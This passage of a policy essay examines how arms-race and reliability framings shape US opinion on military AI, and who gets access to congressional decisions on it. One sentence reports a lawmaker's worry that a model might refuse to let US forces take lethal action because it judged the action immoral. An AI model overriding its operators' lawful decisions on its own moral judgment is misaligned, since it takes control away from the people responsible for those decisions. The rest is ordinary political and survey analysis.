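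### Experiments on race and threat

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and then asks them all the same question, so any difference in the answers comes from the text or from chance. The most direct test of race language is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, for which GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group of roughly 500 read nothing more. The other three groups, of about the same size, each read a short news article:

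- a National Security Council official urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking giving the same warning and appealing to common humanity

All four groups then rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

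The official's message made little difference to either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. GovAI does not say what the 27% is a percentage of, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Hawking's article contained the same warning and had no clear effect. Perhaps people trusted Musk more on this subject, or the result was due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 26%.

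The design may also have hidden the effect of race language, because the control group had read about an arms race too. Many people had probably absorbed the idea before the survey began, so they would have learned nothing new from a message about staying ahead of China. In a separate question, 52% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for America's.

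On average, respondents weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers on the two had almost no correlation (-0.05). Most did not see the policies as alternatives, so politicians who present cooperation as surrender are describing a choice that much of the public does not recognise.

News about what other countries are building seems to have more effect than a general call to compete. *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that either rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear alone does not easily explain the effect of news about allies. People may find a weapon more acceptable when others have it. The news did not change support for international cooperation to limit such weapons.

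The 2025 Gallup survey found a similar effect. Strong support for AI-enabled weapons roughly doubled, to 25%, when people considered other countries developing them first, according to Axios. Gallup asked the same people both questions, so some may have changed their answer because they thought they were expected to. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, reports Michael Horowitz saying in a lecture that Americans' moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are developing these weapons. That is clearly not true for many people, since a third of Gallup's respondents remained opposed.

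Mentioning national security had a smaller effect in *Adopting AI* (2023), which used surveys from 2018 and 2020. Average support for autonomous weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance for American security, so most people presumably kept roughly the same view.

*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports an experiment, not about AI, in which warnings about China raised support for an assertive foreign policy by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the speaker belonged to. The two groups therefore stayed as far apart as before. This may help explain why both parties in Congress talk about a race but still disagree about the rules.

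### Experiments on reliability and ethics

Information about mistakes has the largest effects. In June 2022, *Algorithmic Aversion?* gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. To attack a training camp in a village, a commander could use a drone flown by a human pilot or one whose software chose the target. Respondents said which drone they preferred. The researchers varied what they told respondents about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

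| What respondents learned | Effect on the odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the risk | Starting point | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | Twice the odds in the row above | 13% |
| The autonomous drone is modestly safer | Ten times the odds in the row above | 60% |
| The autonomous drone is much safer | No significant change from the row above | 65% |

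The study reports the 7% directly, and the other shares follow from its odds ratios. The jump between the second and third rows is very large for a survey experiment. A separate group of 300 people, given no information, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. This suggests that the jump was so large because the experiment corrected a strong assumption many people already held.

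Respondents also had to choose between two drones that did the same job. Once they learned that one was less likely to kill civilians, most had little reason to prefer the other. In a real dispute, few people would accept a defence ministry's or manufacturer's estimate of that risk without asking where it came from. But the result shows how framing the question around reliability could produce the best argument for autonomous weapons. That framing helps critics only while the evidence on reliability is missing or bad.

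The same pattern appeared in a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues. People in all four countries responded to information about targeting risks in much the same way. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This is some evidence against the view that people will accept anything if the opponent is frightening enough, though the experiment did not present the opponent as a rival in AI.

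Ethical frames have had much less testing. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, telling one group that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths did not make the autonomous drone more popular. Yet in another sample, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. People can see the problem when asked about it, but it does not seem to drive their choice. The researchers only compared people who cared more about human dignity with people who cared less, and found a limited link between that concern and opposition to the weapons.

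Charli Carpenter complained about this imbalance in 2016, because Horowitz had tested reasons to approve of autonomous weapons but not whether support fell when they killed civilians or malfunctioned. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter cited research on ordinary drones by Sarah Kreps, who found that public support dropped when pollsters stopped assuming that strikes were legal and effective, and dropped further when they mentioned civilian casualties. Horowitz agreed that warnings would probably increase opposition, and called for tests of moral, humanitarian and military frames on both sides. A decade later, experiments still test reasons to approve more than reasons to object.

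The evidence is also thin because these experiments measured opinions on autonomous weapons or military AI in general, and none covered a language model that ranks targets for an officer. Each measured opinions minutes after people read a paragraph. Nobody has shown how long the effects last, or whether ministers or generals respond as the public does.

### What if the race is real?

Supporters of the race frame think it is accurate. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China is building up military technology for aims that conflict with America's, including an invasion of Taiwan. It expects Beijing to sign limits on AI and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. It compares the cheating it expects with German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control.

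*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because most uses of a general-purpose technology have nothing to do with weapons. But they agree that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI. Race language is therefore more defensible in a debate about targeting software than in one about state consumer laws.

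Even if the race is real, it does not determine what a government should do. The argument about cheating is a serious reason to demand inspections, because software is much harder to inspect than missiles. But it is irrelevant to whether the Pentagon should test its own systems, since a model that misreads targets leaves an American commander worse off whatever rules China follows.

Abiri breaks the case for speed into three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that the benefits of speed outweigh the risks. The first looks weak, since Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A supporter of speed could answer that AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a small lead might widen instead of closing. That is possible and would make the race frame much stronger,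 but unlike "we must win", it is a claim that people can examine.

The public seems to accept the goal of American leadership in AI, but not every sacrifice for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matched the White House's picture of a competitive race. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% of Americans said that American leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. And in a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people preferred international rules to national ones more strongly for military AI than for AI in workplaces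 or policing. In securitisation theory's terms, much of this audience believes in the threat but has not agreed to the exceptional measures.

### Do frames only dress up interests?

Another objection is that organisations decide what they want first, then choose a frame to support it. A company that wants contracts and fewer rules will talk about China because that works in Washington, and would find another argument if it didn't. There is good evidence for this. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a years-long campaign. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traces how the leading laboratories first promised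 benefits for all humanity and later described a zero-sum contest.

The argument that regulating American technology companies would help China is older than frontier AI. In his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Companies' interests explain why they promote the argument about China better than they explain why officials believe it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces an account by journalists who spoke privately with senior members of the Biden administration. Every background conversation came back to China, and the officials were blunter about it than in public. If China had been only an excuse, they would have needed it more in public. The officials seem to have been sincere, though they may have been mistaken and companies may have encouraged their belief.

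A frame may limit which arguments sound reasonable without determining what any one person does. Anthropic refused to sign the Pentagon's clause, even though its interests and its preferred frame both favoured signing. Amodei had told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries, and the company stood to lose revenue and government goodwill.

To separate the effect of framing from that of interests properly, researchers would need to compare officials who have the same interests but heard different frames. Nobody has published such a study of military AI. For now, it is fair to say that talk of an AI race makes some policies easier to defend, but not that it caused them.

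### Alarm on the other side

Critics of military AI also choose frightening words. "Killer robots" is a campaign slogan, and Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) opened by saying that the threat from these weapons "looms large". Stop Killer Robots warned in 2024 that such technology reduces people "to data points". *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) connects that phrase with research on how new weapons affect the way people see an enemy. The campaign follows the pattern that Buzan and colleagues described. It presents a grave threat, says that time to act is running out, and calls for an exceptional measure, in this case banning a weapon before most armies have it. Even Abiri, who criticises people for talking as if they were in the Cold War, uses a title that borrows from the nuclear doctrine of "mutually assured destruction".

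This is not dishonest, since a weapon that chooses whom to kill is alarming. States can also repeal a ban if the alarm proves false, though an army that went without a useful weapon may have lost lives in the meantime. Waiving testing rules because of a false alarm could lead to a strike on the wrong building, which nobody can undo.

However, the slogan also has a drawback for the campaigners. It drew so much attention to autonomous weapons that diplomats have spent years trying to define them, and the working description in their draft text does not cover a model that ranks sixty buildings for an officer who has three minutes to look at each.

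## Who has access to the places where decisions are made?

At six hearings on military technology and AI held by the armed services committees of Congress between 2023 and 2026, ten of the 19 witnesses worked for the Pentagon, six for technology companies and three for think tanks. None came from a human rights group or a university. A humanitarian lawyer with the best argument about targeting software cannot persuade a committee that never hears it. Access also depends on security clearances, confidential contracts, advisory posts and money, sometimes for good reasons.

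### Clearances and closed sessions

Americans can get a security clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them for a particular job, and they then see only what that job requires. An engineer who installs a model on a classified network can get a clearance this way, but a researcher who thinks the model is unsafe usually has no sponsor. People who have handled the most sensitive material must also let the government review what they write about it before they publish.

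Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but they often discuss it only with officials. On 25 March 2025, senators met US Cyber Command, the research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office behind closed doors. They then held an open session with two companies and the research organisation RAND, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). The public could not tell whether the officials and the outside witnesses disagreed.

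At a hearing in May 2026, after a classified briefing on AI competition with China, Senator Elissa Slotkin called for having the conversation "out in public as much as we can" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Science and Technology Priorities*, hearing transcript, 2026). She wanted people to understand that the country is in a race, so a more public debate would not necessarily be more sceptical.

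Confidential contracts put critics at a similar disadvantage. The Pentagon and its supplier know the exact limits on a model's use, while everyone else has had to rely on published extracts, leaks and the papers that The Intercept sued to obtain.

### Whom the committees invite

A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides who testifies, but House rules let the minority choose the witnesses for at least one day of hearings on any subject. The best long-term evidence on these choices is *Called to Testify*, a study of more than 6,500 witness appearances before the House Armed Services Committee. It covers the Congresses of 1975–76, 1985–86 and 1995–96, and every Congress from 2001 to 2016.

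The researchers classed each witness as a government civilian, a member of the military or a nongovernment witness, and counted people each time they testified. Nongovernment witnesses averaged 25% of the total, ranging from 18% in 2005–06 to 36% in 1995–96. Their share did not rise or fall steadily over time. It may have been slightly higher when different parties controlled the House and the White House.

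Critics appear less often than the 25% figure suggests, because the category also includes defence contractors, former officials, state governments and associations of service members. The data end in 2016, before Project Maven began, so they cannot show who testifies about frontier AI.

More recent hearings give a rough idea. The table counts witnesses by their employer at the time.

| Hearing | Company | Think tank | University | Government | Rights group |
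|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 19 April 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House, 18 July 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House, 22 March 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Senate, 25 March 2025 (open session) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House, 14 May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Senate, 19 May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Lantos Commission, 2026 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** | **1** | **10** | **2** |

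Congress held other hearings on the subject in these years, and the two in May 2026 dealt with military technology in general. The count can show that the armed services committees sometimes discuss military AI without any rights group present, but it is too small to show how often. Even if one in five of the committees' outside witnesses came from rights groups, a random set of nine, the number in the first six rows, would include none about 13% of the time. The count also cannot show whether anyone asked to testify and was refused.

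The transcripts help explain why the lists look as they do. Senator Joe Manchin opened the first hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), by saying the subject was private-sector AI "that may have benefits for the Department of Defense". Companies were obvious witnesses on that subject. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, recommended spending at least 5% of the budget on capabilities "that will terrify our adversaries". The Cipher Brief reported that Sankar later testified at a House field hearing in Silicon Valley on industry's view of defence buying.

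Three months after Manchin's hearing, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI listed the company's Pentagon customers and asked Congress to fund new AI programmes, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Both companies stood to gain from what their executives recommended.

But you can't always predict what witnesses will say from who employs them. RAND runs three research centres for the Pentagon, yet its president, Jason Matheny, wanted the government to make companies report large training runs. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an ethicist at the software company DataRobot, told the House hearing that developers had often treated ethics as a secondary concern and had harmed people as a result. The committees therefore hear some criticism from company staff, but nobody at these hearings had the job of representing civilians in places where the military uses its weapons.

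When all the witnesses are officials, lawmakers tend to press them to move faster. The Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, opened the March 2024 hearing by complaining about the Pentagon's slow progress and told the three witnesses, "I assume we all agree that speed is essential". The House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025) records no outside witness who might have disagreed. Two years later, Emil Michael appeared before the same subcommittee with the heads of the Pentagon's AI office and its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology (Michael, 2026, in *Science and Technology Posture*).

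### An absent party

On 19 May 2026, Anthropic's lawyers argued against the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. The same day, Michael testified in the Senate with three other Pentagon officials, and nobody from Anthropic was there to reply. Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management, targeting, intercepting drones and developing weapons, according to the transcript in *Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision to Brand Anthropic a Risk*, published by Senator Mark Kelly's office. An Anthropic witness could have said that the company had given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and still insisted on two.

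Senator Kelly made up for some of this. He asked how the Pentagon could leave a supposed sabotage risk with troops who were fighting Iran. Michael answered that the department had frozen the code and stopped all updates. Kelly then asked whether the other developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms because they saw what happened to Anthropic. "Absolutely not," Michael replied, but he then conceded that this might be true of OpenAI. A well-prepared senator can get a useful admission, but has only a few minutes for questions and doesn't know the company's contract as well as the company does.

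### Where the rights groups were heard

Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch testified to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but cannot write or amend bills. The other witnesses at the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), came from the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission invited the witnesses to discuss autonomous targeting as well as decision support, which is the use of frontier AI that treaty negotiators have mostly left aside.

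The hearing was probably the one on 16 September that Oliverio (2026) describes in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Witnesses there told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. By then, both armed services committees had approved their drafts of the annual defence bill, and the House had passed its version.

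Groups that are not invited to testify can still write to a committee. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the leaders of both armed services committees to guarantee that service members have the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate committee adopted rules on human judgment that month. Senators' own bills explain this better than the letter does, but the result shows that an argument can succeed without a witness to make it, though it probably needs a sponsor on the committee.

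Members also hear from companies outside formal hearings. Gallagher said in July 2023 that the subcommittee had talked with Elon Musk the week before. In 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. One Republican there worried that a model might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral, and a Democrat raised the use of AI in the war with Iran.

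### Advisory posts and careers

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should use AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each had a senior employee among its 15 members. Other members came from research institutes, a university, venture capital and In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the intelligence agencies. No member came from a humanitarian, disarmament or civil-liberties organisation.

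The commission, which finished its work in 2021, called for far more spending on AI and opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but it also wanted agencies to report on how new AI systems affect civil rights and liberties. In December 2022, the four technology companies with a member on the commission won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Congress had taken advice on buying technology from people whose employers sold it. The contract is not evidence that the seats helped the companies, because they were the obvious bidders anyway.

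Outsiders had to go to court to watch the commission at work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2019 after failing to get the commission's records. In June 2020, more than a year after the commission began work, a judge ruled that it had to hold open meetings. The commission's influence has outlasted it. In 2023, Manchin praised its recommendations, many of which Congress had enacted, and his first witness, Matheny, had been a member.

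People also carry contacts and assumptions between employers. Dan Tadross, who testified for Scale AI in 2025, had served as a marine and helped set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center during that service. David Ferris of the AI developer Cohere, who testified beside Tadross, had spent the last two years of a Canadian military career working for the US Joint Staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 of the largest defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior or procurement officials in 2019.

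This experience is useful, because someone who has run a military AI programme knows which rules are unworkable. But officials who hope for a job in industry have a reason not to antagonise future employers, and rights groups have far fewer jobs to offer. Not all former officials go into industry. Joe Chapa, the university witness at the Lantos hearing, used to be the Air Force's chief adviser on AI ethics.

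### Lobbying and think-tank money

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In 2024, the year before the Pentagon signed its first agreements with frontier developers, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent far more than either, about $24 million.

These totals cover every subject, from copyright to energy, so they do not show how much lobbying concerned defence. The reports list the bills and agencies, but not which officials the lobbyists met or what they discussed. Spending also does not guarantee a favourable outcome. Anthropic was excluded from defence work even though it had lobbyists, a Pentagon contract, top-secret clearance and a meeting with Hegseth.

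Think tanks are harder to assess because many do not name all their donors. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, examined 50 leading American think tanks. It found that major Pentagon contractors had given them at least $34.7 million over five years. The Atlantic Council received $10.2 million of this and CNAS $6.6 million. The US government gave at least $1.49 billion, nearly all of it to RAND, mostly as payment for research.

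Donors can affect a debate without dictating its conclusions. A think tank with a contractor's grant can employ several people to study how the Pentagon should buy AI, and those people will be available when a committee needs a witness at short notice. Matheny's testimony suggests that government money does not prevent unwelcome advice, though one example cannot show what researchers leave unsaid.

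### Subjects outside the scope

A rule or a report can also shut people out by not covering the military. The EU's AI Act gives civil-society groups a place on an advisory forum and requires checks on high-risk systems, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. As a result, a European campaigner who can challenge a hiring program under the Act has no equivalent way to challenge military targeting software.

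The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence. If a developer sells a general-purpose model to European civilians as well as to an army, the model must still meet the AI Act's rules. Regulators therefore get some information about the model, but not about how the army uses it.

Research on AI governance can also leave out military uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but explicitly excludes them. A country could therefore do well on all of the report's 22 indicators even if its armed forces used an untested model to choose targets.

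Leaving out military use was practical, because the contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and a UNESCO office, who might not have agreed on anything if they had to discuss weapons. Qiao and colleagues were also open about leaving it out. But if most broad studies of frontier AI do the same, the evidence on its military use will come mainly from armed forces, suppliers and campaigners, who all have a position to defend.

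### Secrecy, expertise and speed

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some people out. An enemy who knew which images a model misreads could use that knowledge to disguise a missile launcher. Secrecy is much harder to justify for general rules. The Pentagon publishes Directive 3000.09 and Hegseth's AI strategy in full, and neither reveals how to defeat a particular system. Disclosing whether a contract permits the profiling of Americans would not reveal that either.

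Expertise only partly justifies who gets access, because targeting software raises questions that call for different experts. A Palantir engineer knows how the software ranks buildings, but the people who know how a school gets recorded as a barracks are those who have investigated air strikes, and few of them work for the Pentagon or its suppliers.

When troops need a fix within days, such as software that stops incoming drones, commanders should not have to wait for a public consultation. But contracts and policies last for years, and a few weeks of public comment would delay them only slightly.

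Restricted access also harms the military, because insiders make mistakes that outsiders could correct, such as the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely. Such mistakes become more likely when fewer insiders can object. Michael told senators in May that the AI office, DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit had all come under his leadership, which he said reduced duplication. This arrangement also means that many of the officials best placed to question his decisions report to him.

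### Opening the process

Publishing contract terms is the easiest remedy, and it has already worked once. After OpenAI released extracts from its contract, critics could attack specific terms, and the Pentagon then accepted stricter wording on surveillance. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish the usage and oversight terms of every frontier AI contract, while letting it withhold technical details such as how a filter detects a forbidden request. The armed services committees would receive the full text. Outsiders still wouldn't learn how the military uses a model, but they could debate the terms that govern its use.

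Witness lists would be easy to improve. The House already requires nongovernment witnesses to disclose related federal contracts and payments from foreign governments. The minority party could use its right to call witnesses to invite a rights group or an independent tester before the committee drafts its bill.

Public consultation suits general policies better than individual purchases. American law exempts military functions from the usual duty to invite public comments on new rules, but the Pentagon can invite them anyway. Its Defense Innovation Board held public listening sessions before proposing ethical principles for AI in 2019, and in 2020 the department adopted principles based on that proposal. In Britain, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons issued an open call for evidence in 2023.

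An open consultation does not give all contributors equal influence. The White House received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, and officials are more likely to remember one from Google than one from a schoolteacher. Consultation works better if officials have to publish the main objections and answer them.

Only people with clearances can check the parts that must stay secret, and they can reach unwelcome conclusions. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can see classified material, reported publicly that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records lacked a sound legal basis, more than a year before an appeals court agreed. But a president can easily stop such reviewers. In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

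Reviewers inside the Pentagon are even easier to neglect. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Three people cannot examine the models that eight companies are supplying to classified networks, whatever formal authority their office has.

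GAO itself may be better suited to this work. It reports to Congress, some of its auditors already have clearances, and its head serves a 15-year term that a president alone cannot cut short. Congress could ask it to hire AI testers, examine classified systems and publish what it safely can. GAO cannot stop the Pentagon from using a model, so the armed services committees would have to act on its findings.
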